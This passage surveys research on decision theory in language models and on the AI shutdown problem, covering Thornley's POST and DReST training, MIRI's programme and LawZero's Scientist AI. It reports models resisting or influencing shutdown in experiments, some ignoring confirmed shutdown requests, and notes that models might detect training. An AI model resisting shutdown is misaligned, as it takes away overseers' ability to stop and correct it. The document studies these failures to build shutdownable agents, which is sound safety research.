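The only difference is that the evidential formula lets the choice of action change the probability that the million is there.

One-boxers point out that they end up richer. A hundred of them would collect about $99 million in total, and a hundred two-boxers about $1.1 million. Two-boxers accept these figures but reply that the predictor decided who would be rich before anyone chose, and that every one-boxer gave up $1,000 for no reason.

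Two-boxers also have a counterexample to evidential decision theory, the smoking lesion. In this imaginary case, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Someone who enjoys smoking seems to have no reason to stop, yet a simple version of the theory implies that they shouldn't smoke, because smoking is evidence that they have the lesion. Defenders of the theory answer that a person who notices the urge to smoke already has this evidence, and the decision adds nothing to it.

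A third theory, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory, is meant to get both cases right. It treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function and recommends the output that would be best if produced everywhere the function is computed. An agent following the theory takes one box, because an accurate predictor must in effect compute the agent's function, and smokes, because the lesion does not compute that function.

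Philosophers have not settled whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. Two-boxing was the most common answer in a 2020 survey of philosophers, with about 39 percent, according to the blog post *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) still treats evidential and causal decision theory as competing schools, and says that writers on the subject often leave key concepts vague.

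### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. The link is easiest to see in Soares and Fallenstein's version, in which a program plays against its exact copy. Suppose the players are two copies of a language model, and the first copy receives these points:

| | Second copy cooperates | Second copy defects |
|---|---|---|
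| First copy cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| First copy defects | 2 | 0 |

Defecting earns the first copy one extra point whatever the second copy does, just as taking the open box in Newcomb's problem earns an extra $1,000. The second copy's cooperation corresponds to the $1 million, since the first copy's choice can't cause it but can be evidence of it. Causal decision theory therefore recommends defecting, while evidential decision theory recommends cooperating if the copies always choose alike.

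Real language models complicate this, because they usually choose their words partly at random. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, explains that if a model already knows it cooperates 70 percent of the time, its choice on one occasion gives it no new information about its copy, so even evidential decision theory recommends defecting.

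Now suppose the model considers every rate of cooperation equally likely. Its copy then has a 2/3 chance of cooperating if the model cooperates and a 1/3 chance if it defects. Cooperating is worth 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 of a point, and defecting is worth 1/3 × 2 = 2/3. With these payoffs, evidential decision theory recommends cooperating only if the copy's chance of cooperating is more than 50 percentage points higher when the model cooperates than when it defects. A model that defects against its copy is therefore not necessarily following causal decision theory.

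It therefore matters what an experiment measures. It may test whether a model can work out what a theory recommends, which theory the model endorses, how it acts in a game, or how training changes any of these.

### Understanding a theory and endorsing it

*A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024), by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, tests understanding of decision theories separately from endorsement of them. Some questions have a correct answer, such as what causal decision theory would recommend in a situation. Others ask about attitudes, such as what the agent should actually do. A committed one-boxer can still answer the first kind correctly, for example by saying that causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

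The dataset, now called DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, 407 on capability and 130 on attitudes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes scores only for the capability questions, on which random guessing would get 40 percent. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Claude Fable 5 answered 98 percent of them correctly, missing about eight. The capability questions can therefore hardly distinguish between the best models any longer.

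On the attitude questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found that models that scored better on the capability questions, and on general tests of ability, tended to favour the evidential answers, including one-boxing. Anthropic found the same pattern among its own recent models. It also found that a single model agreed more with evidential decision theory when it had more computation for reasoning. Differences in training can't explain this change within a single model, because its weights stayed the same.

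Oesterheld and colleagues compared capability and attitude questions about the same scenarios. A model's general capability still helped to predict its attitude after they accounted for how well it understood the particular scenario. It is therefore not enough to suppose that all models lean equally towards the evidential answer and that stronger ones are just better at working out which answer that is.

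Training data could also explain the pattern. Much of the online writing about Newcomb's problem comes from the forum LessWrong, where one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing in a 2013 survey. Newer models may have been trained on more of this material or retain it better. The correlation between capability and rejecting causal decision theory is also 0.97 among Anthropic's models but only about 0.55 among OpenAI's. It would be odd for the developer to matter so much if good reasoning alone led to one-boxing.

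### Evidential or functional?

The label "evidential" may also be wrong. When Claude Mythos 5 answered the attitude questions with the most computation available, it mentioned functional decision theory in most of its reasoning. Anthropic looked at 102 answers in which the model explicitly worked out what this theory or a close relative recommends. In 90 of them, the model concluded that the functional and evidential theories agreed, and it always chose the answer they both recommended. In the other 12, it concluded that they disagreed, and it chose the functional answer 10 times. Functional decision theory therefore fits 100 of the 102 answers, and evidential decision theory fits at most 92.

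One of the 12 cases involved a blackmailer who can predict perfectly whether a company will pay. The blackmailer sends a letter only if there is no scandal and the company would pay, or if there is a scandal and it would refuse. Paying costs $100 million and a scandal costs $150 million. Once the letter has arrived, evidential decision theory recommends paying, because paying would prove that there is no scandal. But the payment can't prevent a scandal, and a company that is disposed to pay will receive the letter whenever there isn't one. If the probability of a scandal is 1 percent, a company disposed to pay loses $100.5 million on average, while one that refuses loses $1.5 million. Causal and functional decision theory both recommend refusing.

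Mythos 5 refused, but it also recognised the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled their conclusion, and noted the "expected answer". It may have been reporting what it had read, or what it thought the examiner wanted, instead of a view that would guide its actions.

DTBench can't easily show which decision theory a model prefers, because evidential and functional decision theory give the same answer to nearly all its questions. Members of the DTBench team explained this in comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of an earlier Anthropic model. Excluding questions that also measure other things, they counted 17 on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not consistently choose the evidential answer. The two theories agreed on 13 of those, so calling the model functional rather than evidential would not explain its answers to them.

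An informal test in *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* suggests that some models one-box more from habit than from a decision theory. All seven models tested in early 2026 took one box. The author then lowered the prize in the closed box from $1,000,000 to $1,001. With a 99 percent accurate predictor, one-boxing was then worth about $991 and two-boxing about $1,010, so evidential, causal and functional decision theory all recommend taking both boxes. Of the six models that answered, only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two-boxing. Grok did the calculation correctly and still took one box. The author asked each model only a few times, so the test doesn't show how often models make this mistake.

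### How models act when told they are similar

A model may say one action is right but take another when points are at stake. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) had nine language models play a one-round prisoner's dilemma. The researchers told each model its similarity to the other player as a score from 0 to 100 percent, and collected ten decisions for each score.

When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0 percent to always cooperating at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini always defected, GPT-4o chose more or less at random, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent but never at 100 percent.

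Many models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. With the payoffs in the table above and a score of *b*, cooperating is then worth *b* − (1 − *b*) = 2*b* − 1 and defecting is worth 0, so cooperating is better when *b* is greater than one half.

Kundu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general theory of games. An agent that considers changing its strategy assumes that the other player will make the same change with probability *b* and otherwise keep its current strategy. When *b* = 0, this gives the Nash equilibrium, in which each player takes the other's strategy as fixed, and when *b* = 1, it gives the best outcome exact copies can reach by acting alike. They proved that in their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium of this kind when *b* is above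 one half.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated out of self-interest. They regularly mentioned maximizing their own points and rarely mentioned the total for both players. As the score rose, they also argued more often that similar reasoners will reach the same decision.

But some models cooperated even when the similarity score carried no information about how the other player would behave. In one test, the prompt said that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to it anyway. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly recognised it as noise, though even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100 percent. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. No version of evidential decision theory recommends cooperating because of a coin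 toss, so part of the effect seems to come from the word "similar" itself.

The researchers also calculated real similarity scores by comparing the models' answers on existing tests, then had the models play each other. With scores based on moral dilemmas or personality questions, the models recovered about 72 percent of the possible gain from cooperation. They recovered almost none with scores based on a very hard exam, because they had answered it differently and so received low similarity scores. When the models rated each other's similarity themselves, they recovered 40 to 80 percent. Similarity scores are therefore a promising way to get AI systems to cooperate, but they are easy to abuse, since anyone who can invent a high score can make some models cooperate with a player that intends to defect.

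### How training changes a model's decision theory

Reinforcement learning might push models towards causal decision theory without anyone intending it. Bell and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in some settings where rewards depend on an agent's general policy as well as its individual actions, one class of learning agents can settle only on policies typical of causal decision theory. Alex Mallen argued in 2026 that language models that seek reward will probably behave this way too.

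*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* tested the idea on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers wrote 32 versions of a prisoner's dilemma between copies of the model. In one, two stallholders each decide whether to cut prices. In another, each copy writes a haiku, and the score depends on whether the poems mention a river. A lone defector received 2 points in some versions and 10 in others. The prompts avoided words such as "prisoner" and "defect", but Kimi still reliably recognised the dilemma.

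At each training step, Kimi answered every prompt 16 times. The researchers scored each answer by the average number of points it would earn against the other 15, and trained Kimi to give answers that scored above the group's average more often. Suppose 12 answers cooperate and 4 defect, with the payoffs in the table above. A cooperator meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, for an average of (11 − 4)/15 ≈ 0.47. A defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, for an average of 24/15 = 1.6. Training therefore makes defection more common, and the same happens with any other mixture. Eventually every answer defects and earns 0, although each would have earned 1 if all had cooperated.

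The grading compares actions while holding the other copies' choices fixed, as causal reasoning does, so Kimi could be expected to learn to defect in these games. The more interesting question was whether its opinions about decision theory would also change.

After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory when asked which theory is correct, in a test with 1,000 samples. The number of times it called cooperation between copies irrational rose from 0 to 18 out of 20. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from evidential to causal and 2 moved the other way, a net change on about 32 percent of the questions that Kimi had originally given an evidential answer.

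The evidence that the shift spread to abstract questions is more mixed than the headline figures suggest. Of the 24 answers that moved to the causal side, 21 concerned specific situations, such as games with several players or choices involving a predictor. Only 3 were abstract, and so were both of the answers that moved the other way. The evidence that Kimi's abstract views changed therefore comes mainly from the direct question about which theory is correct. Further support comes from a DTBench question that the researchers sampled many more times, which describes LessWrong's preference for one-boxing and asks which theory the model agrees with more. On that question, the share of causal answers rose from 11.8 to 25.4 percent.

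Kimi's new opinion also depended on the wording, which suggests that it had no settled theory. The trained model usually called cooperation between copies irrational, but when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it answered "no" all 20 times. In its reasoning, it reverted to LessWrong's view that cooperation is rational.

The study shows that this effect is possible, but not how large it would be in ordinary training. The researchers trained a single model, in a simple setting chosen to produce the effect cheaply. Companies are unlikely to train their models on dilemmas between exact copies, and more varied games would probably push less consistently in one direction. But companies may use far more training of this general kind, and they could also train a model towards whichever theory they prefer. So far the strongest models show no sign of the shift.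 In the same study, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both named functional decision theory as the correct one 100 times out of 100.

### Classifying the experiments

The decision theories behind these experiments are meant for any agent, including people, language models and machines nobody has designed yet. The assumed AI is therefore "any agent", the method is experiment, and the test systems are current language models.

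Some individual claims should be classified differently. The finding that a certain kind of training changed Kimi's opinions is about a model built by current methods, and it may or may not carry over to other agents. Kundu and colleagues prove equilibrium results that apply to any players who reason in the way described.

Any claim that one of the theories is correct still rests on argument. Kundu and colleagues make this point about their own model of cooperation, which a causal decision theorist would reject however well it predicted what language models do. Measuring who earns more wouldn't settle the dispute either, because one-boxers and two-boxers already agree that one-boxers will leave with more money. They disagree about whether that makes one-boxing rational.

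## Experiments on a theory of agents that do not resist shutdown

Engineers can also use a theory of agents to decide what to train for. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has tried this with the shutdown problem, which Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues posed in 2015. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley describes it as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

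People can easily shut down MuZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, because it can't anticipate a shutdown or prevent one. A more capable agent could disable its shutdown button, copy itself to another server or make threats. It would often have a reason to, since it could achieve most goals more easily if it kept running. An agent that wanted to be shut down would also be a problem, because it might misbehave to get someone to press the button.

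### Why many agents would interfere with the button

Suppose an agent can leave the button alone, make it less likely that someone presses it, or make it more likely. These actions change nothing else. Thornley proves that an agent with any preference about whether someone presses the button will reliably interfere with it if the agent meets six conditions:

1. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
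2. It predicts what it would do at the next step and takes this into account now.
3. It doesn't care, in itself, whether it has tried to interfere with the button.
4. It doesn't care about shifts of probability between outcomes that it ranks equally.
5. If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
6. It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B to a lower one.

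This theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but a second theorem shows that such agents are rare if their preferences are complete. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, in which case the slightest improvement to either option would make the agent prefer it.

To be useful, an agent trained to discover facts must generally prefer finding more facts to finding fewer. Suppose it can find between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, which gives 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If three facts in a short life tie with two in a long life, then three in a long life must be better than both. Each short life can therefore tie with at most one long life. That leaves at least 30 pairs in which the agent prefers one life to the other, and so has a reason to change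 when it shuts down.

Interfering with the shutdown button usually takes time or resources, but this won't always deter an agent. A third theorem shows that if an agent has complete preferences and will ever accept less now for more later, it will in some cases also give up part of its goal now to influence the button later. More patient agents will give up more, which is awkward because patience is also part of what makes an agent useful.

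An agent that never interferes must break at least one of the theorems' conditions, so the theorems also provide a list of possible solutions. Training an agent to dislike interfering would break condition 3, but Thornley doubts that anyone could confirm that the dislike was strong and general enough. He chose to drop the completeness condition instead.

### Preferences only between lives of the same length

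*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, from its first action until it shuts down. A POST-agent may prefer one ten-step trajectory to another, but it has no preference between a ten-step trajectory and a twenty-step one, however much better one of them is.

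"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. In Thornley's example, someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. Adding chips improves the mint, but the person still doesn't prefer it to pistachio, which is impossible if preferences are complete.

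Thornley argues that an agent that chooses randomly between lifespans need not resist shutdown at random. In the real world, he says, no action makes one lifespan certain, so resisting shutdown only changes the probabilities. Someone who is happy to let a coin decide between two things has no reason to pay to bias the coin. From POST and assumptions of this kind, Thornley proves a property he calls Neutrality: the agent never gives up anything it values to shift probability between lifespans.

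His main example is a badly misaligned agent that cares only about making paperclips.

| | Paperclips if it shuts down early | Paperclips if it shuts down late | Chance of shutting down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each lifespan, and it allows shutdown because doing so gives one more paperclip for both lifespans. The argument works even though the agent has a terrible goal, which is why Thornley sees POST as a backstop in case other methods of alignment fail.

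Neutrality rules out resistance only when resisting has some downside for the agent. An agent that could resist with no downside might do so at random, so the proof also assumes that resistance always has one. POST by itself also doesn't stop an agent from building other agents that lack POST, if building them helps it at every lifespan.

Incomplete preferences also have a well-known weakness. The ice cream eater might swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up worse off. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that such preferences lead agents to play strictly dominated strategies, which are worse than an available alternative whatever happens. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* presents theorems against this claim. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid such strategies by making a plan and sticking to it. Engineers only need this to be possible, though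 some philosophers consider it irrational because the agent's choices then depend on its past.

### A reward for varying the length

Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce agents that make the same choice every time. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, therefore introduced a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays through the same environment many times, and its reward shrinks each time it repeats a length. In round *i*, collecting a coin of value *c* earns

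λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, *a* is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, and *k* is the number of lengths available. The last term, *m*, is the most the agent could collect in a round of the chosen length. Dividing by *m* makes the best short round and the best long round worth the same.

Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects as much as it can. If it starts with a short life, its rewards over three rounds are as follows.

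| Earlier choices | Next choice | Exponent | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Short | 0 | 1.00 |
| Short | Short | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 0.95 |
| Short | Long | 0 − 1/2 = −1/2 | 1.05 |
| Short, short | Short | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.90 |
| Short, short | Long | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1.11 |
| Short, long | Either | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1.00 |

An agent that chooses the short life every time earns 2.85 in total, while one that tosses a fair coin in each round earns 3.00 on average. An agent that remembered its earlier choices could earn 3.06 without choosing at random, by planning to choose short, short, long. The researchers therefore prevent the agent from telling one round from another, so it can't follow such a plan and does best by tossing the coin. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy that maximizes total reward over two or more rounds chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible at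 each length.

### Tests on coin collectors and language models

Thornley and colleagues tested DReST in gridworlds, small boards on which a simple agent moves from cell to cell collecting coins. In the main gridworld, the game lasts four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 in the short game and a coin worth 3 in the long one.

The researchers scored each agent's neutrality by the entropy of its choice of length. With two lengths, the score is 1 if the agent chooses them equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They scored usefulness by the share of the available coin value that the agent collected, given the length it had chosen. Agents trained with an ordinary reward nearly always pressed the button, and scored 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness. Agents trained with DReST scored 0.99 and 0.90.

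In real tasks, engineers may not know *m*, the most that an agent could achieve. When the researchers stopped dividing by *m*, neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. A score of 0.5 means the agent chose the less common length about one time in nine. But these agents were little more than lookup tables, and the researchers tested them only on the boards the agents had trained on.

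Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 boards and tested them on 200 boards with new designs. With two standard training algorithms, the DReST agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality on the new boards, while the ordinary agents scored 0. The DReST agents also scored higher for usefulness, with 0.74 under both algorithms against 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents had done better on the training boards, so the researchers suspect that random choice kept the DReST agents from overfitting to those boards.

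The team also trained two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 written scenarios. Each scenario offered a short life and a long life, with a good and a bad way to spend each. After training, both models chose almost evenly between the two good options in 500 scenarios about other kinds of task, and scored 1.00 for usefulness.

The most important test used another 500 scenarios of a kind the models had not seen in training. In these, a model could make an early shutdown less likely. As in the paperclip example, doing so raised its expected score but lowered its score at each lifespan, so an agent that satisfied Neutrality would never do it.

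| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Scenarios in which influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0% |

The models had trained only on choices whose outcomes were certain, so this is evidence that the training carries over to risky choices. Learning to choose at random would not explain the result, because it would have moved the probabilities towards 0.5, and both ended well below that. An earlier test on Llama-3.2-3B was less clear about whether the model was choosing at random. That model influenced a human overseer in 91 percent of scenarios after ordinary training and 47 percent after DReST training, and the second figure is close to what random choice would produce.

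But neither model became neutral. If Qwen chose actions according to its probabilities, it would still accept a lower score to avoid shutdown about three times in ten. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown, even when doing so left its score unchanged or improved it at every lifespan. It may have partly learned to leave shutdown alone, which is useful but is not the rule in the theory. Qwen followed the theory more closely. It favoured influencing shutdown when this improved its score at every lifespan, and was nearly indifferent when its score stayed the same.

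All of these were multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested DReST on language models that carry out long tasks with real tools. They also don't know whether POST is easier to instil reliably than good goals, though they think it is, because POST is simple and anyone can observe how long an agent ran. If they are wrong, POST would be a poor backstop, since it might fail in the same cases as the rest of the training.

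### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog prefers to eat it, but once Thorstad asks the dog to drop it, the dog prefers to do so. Similarly, a request to shut down gives an agent evidence that carrying on might be disastrous. An agent that respects people's wishes will also care whether it interferes after such a request, so it violates condition 3.

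This is a good objection to using the theorem alone as evidence that AI will resist shutdown. It is a weaker objection to POST, which is meant for agents that don't care what people want. The paperclip maker learns from a request that people are about to press the button, but the request gives it no reason to expect fewer paperclips if they don't. Thorstad anticipates this point and responds that someone must then argue that such indifferent agents are likely. An agent that sometimes fails to do what people want might still not cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. The disagreement is therefore about how badly training could go wrong, which the theorem doesn't address.

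Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence of resistance weak. In a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, three of thirteen models avoided shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time to finish mathematics problems. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2 percent or less in two of the three, but only to 72 percent in the other, Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

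Newer results partly support Thorstad. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, inserted shutdown requests into records of programming work and let seven models check whether each request was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of cases, depending on the set of tasks. So current models usually obey a clear request, but some carried on working even after confirming that it was genuine.

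Thorstad's other main objection is that POST makes agents less useful. In his example, a game lasts two moves, but an agent can press a button to get three more moves and collect an extra coin. A DReST agent presses it only about half the time, and the loss can be made arbitrarily large by adding coins to the long game. Thorstad compares this to arguing that people shouldn't pay taxes because they would be richer if they hadn't paid, whether or not they go to jail. That ignores that paying keeps them out of jail.

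Thornley had already answered a similar objection in 2025. The tax argument fails because people would rather pay and stay free than not pay and go to jail. A POST-agent has no preference between a long life with two paperclips and a short life with one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

This defends the agent's rationality but doesn't help a user who wanted the extra coins. A neutral agent would never press a button that left it even slightly worse off at each lifespan and otherwise only changed the odds of a longer game. Cullen and colleagues accept that their usefulness score leaves out this loss. They measure usefulness separately for each length because an agent that reliably chose the longer life might also resist shutdown. In practice, the loss would be larger the more often an agent has to extend its own life to do its job, and small if the user decides how long it runs.

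### Do language models have stable preferences?

The theorems assume that an agent has fairly orderly preferences. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested eight language models for such preferences, mainly out of interest in whether AI systems might have welfare.

Each model played a game in which it chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In one version, choosing 3 also led to shutdown, with a severity from 0 to 10. Other versions replaced shutdown with deletion, less computing power, restricted abilities or more human oversight. A final version offered free time for choosing 2. The researchers asked each question 50 times at each level. A model that weighs points against shutdown should choose 3 less often as the severity rises.

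Of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, only 5 showed what the researchers considered meaningful coherence, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. A model could show no trade-off and still be coherent, because the prompt told the models to maximize their points, and a model that always chose 3 would be consistently preferring points. The unstable switches found in 45.8 percent of the combinations are better evidence of incoherence.

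Mikaelson and colleagues count erratic choices as a sign that a model has no stable preferences, but under Thornley's definition, a model that chooses at random between two options only lacks a preference between those two. DReST deliberately produces this pattern. The proposal is to train the required preferences into an agent, so a disorderly model is not a reason to abandon POST. But it is a reason to check the assumptions that the training leaves out, such as that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between options it doesn't rank. Thornley and colleagues plan to test that assumption on language models.

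### From current models to any agent

Thornley's theory is meant to apply to any agent that meets its conditions, but the experiments tested it on coin-collecting agents and small language models. What these experiments show about other agents depends on whether the results are meant as a counterexample, a demonstration that something is possible, or evidence of a general tendency.

A correctly proved theorem has no counterexamples, so if Qwen3-8B chooses randomly between lifespans and still sometimes pays to change its own, it must fail one of the other conditions for Neutrality. But an experiment could refute the expectation that competent agents will meet those conditions without special training, by finding one clearly competent agent that doesn't. Qwen3-8B is a weak candidate because a defender can reasonably say that it isn't competent enough. That defence would be harder to use for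 a much stronger model, and if "competent" came to mean only that an agent meets the conditions, the claim would be true by definition.

The DReST experiments showed that a neural network can learn to choose randomly between lifespans and still do well at each, and that this training can make a language model less willing to give something up to avoid shutdown. One success is enough to show that each result is possible, whatever future AI is like. The experiments don't establish that the same training would work on an agent capable of seriously resisting shutdown.

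A general tendency is much harder to establish, because nobody can sample agents that don't exist yet. Qwen and Llama are both transformers that learned from large amounts of human text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated designs would be. Even one model's behaviour may not carry over to a new setting. Biyani and colleagues found that Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 0.9 percent of shutdown requests on one set of programming tasks and 11.7 percent on another. On the second set, Claude Fable 5 always complied when it could check who had sent the request, but failed to comply 23 percent of the time when it couldn't.

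Thornley gives a reason to expect neutrality, which strengthens the evidence for it. An agent wastes its users' resources if it spends them on choosing between outcomes the users consider equal, so training should remove the habit. If he is right, neutrality should become more reliable as agents become more competent. But DReST works only if the agent can't tell what it chose in earlier rounds, and a more capable agent might find clues. Researchers could compare the two effects by giving the same training to a series of increasingly capable models and testing whether the more capable ones are less willing to spend resources to avoid shutdown.

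## New AI designs studied by building and testing

Thornley's proposal changes the reward a neural network receives in training but keeps the rest of current practice. Other researchers think safe AI needs a different design altogether. While they are still working toward one, some of them write software, plan experiments on parts of a design, or draw on data about the brain, rather than relying only on proofs and arguments.

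### MIRI's software experiments

MIRI, known for its theorems about idealised agents, turned to software in 2017. In its review of that year, it said its new projects relied much more on hands-on programming. It also recruited Edward Kmett, a well-known developer in the programming language Haskell.

*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described the aims only in general terms. The most ambitious was to replace gradient descent, which trains today's networks by gradually adjusting their weights, with an equally general method that would be transparent and easier to align from the start. Soares expected that even if researchers made current systems much more robust, an AGI built on similar principles would be too opaque to align.

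The team wrote programs to test its intuitions and built tools to repeat the process quickly. MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with an unusual kind of mathematician, but now it could use good engineers too. Its interests had changed much less than its methods, and its work was no closer to the AI that companies were building. Soares warned that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction or functional decision theory probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either.

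The programs were not meant to compete with machine learning, and Soares said they wouldn't be sorting cat pictures any time soon. He valued results for making researchers less confused. He conceded that the case for such progress rested mostly on abstract argument and that demonstrations supported it only weakly, so a sceptic would have had to assess the argument as well as the code.

Outsiders could do neither, because MIRI now kept most results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. One worry was that an insight into aligning AI might also make AI more capable. Soares used interval arithmetic as an example of a discovery that would be safe to publish. It replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper limit, which shows how large the rounding error could be, but it doesn't speed up computers. His example of a riskier discovery was probability theory, which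 can't classify photographs by itself but helped people invent the machine learning that does. Soares thought nobody could reliably tell in advance which kind MIRI would make. He also reported that researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about where each idea might lead. He expected MIRI to lose outside feedback, recruits and donations because of the policy.

Because of this secrecy, anyone who judged MIRI by its publications would have missed its change of method and thought it still did mathematics. According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), the 2017 programme had been its largest focus for several years, and its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole. The two public results MIRI found most interesting in 2020 were theoretical.

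In the same update, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. It was moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. He didn't know whether the team had executed it badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some of the staff left, while others tried to rescue the work.

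The project's failure is only weak evidence against replacing gradient descent, since even the people who ran it couldn't say why it failed. It is better evidence about how quickly such work progresses, because after about three years, an organisation that spent more than $7 million in 2020 on all its activities had no result from this programme that its leaders wanted to build on.

### Scientist AI

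LawZero has made its design public but is still building it. Yoshua Bengio launched the organisation in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

Most parts of Scientist AI have a close relative in current systems.

| Part | Existing relative | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Ordinary text | Labels separate measurements and proven results from things people said |
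| Predictor | Language model | It estimates whether a statement is true, not which words come next |
| Explainer | Written reasoning before an answer | It proposes statements that might explain the answer, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is |
| Guardrail | Filter on a model's outputs | It uses the Predictor to compare the risk of answering with the risk of staying silent |

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example of how the parts work together. A user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance at 55 percent. Before releasing this answer, ordinary code has the Predictor estimate how likely a specified harm is if the user receives the answer and if the user doesn't. If releasing the answer would raise the risk too much, the code returns "noprediction" instead.

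An accurate predictor could still be unsafe, because it might influence events to make its forecasts come true. LawZero's example is a footballer in Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match. To remove the incentive to do this, LawZero would grade the Predictor only against a fixed set of data. So its developers couldn't choose between versions by checking which one's forecasts came true after release. They could use what they observed after release only as data for a later training run.

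The published case for the design is still mostly mathematics and argument. One paper on LawZero's list of research papers reports an experiment on existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. The models could often answer perfectly. One of the disturbances imitated dropout, a technique that some developers use only in training, so a model might be able to detect when it is being trained. That possibility is a reason to worry about current models, but the experiment isn't evidence that Scientist AI would work. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero would use to train and evaluate the core components at scale.

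### What experiments on Scientist AI could show

The safety theorem shows which quantities matter. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into groups with similar loss. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and let *C* be the most by which training multiplies that share within a group. Then, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

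If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the limit would be one in 10,000. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either number in practice.

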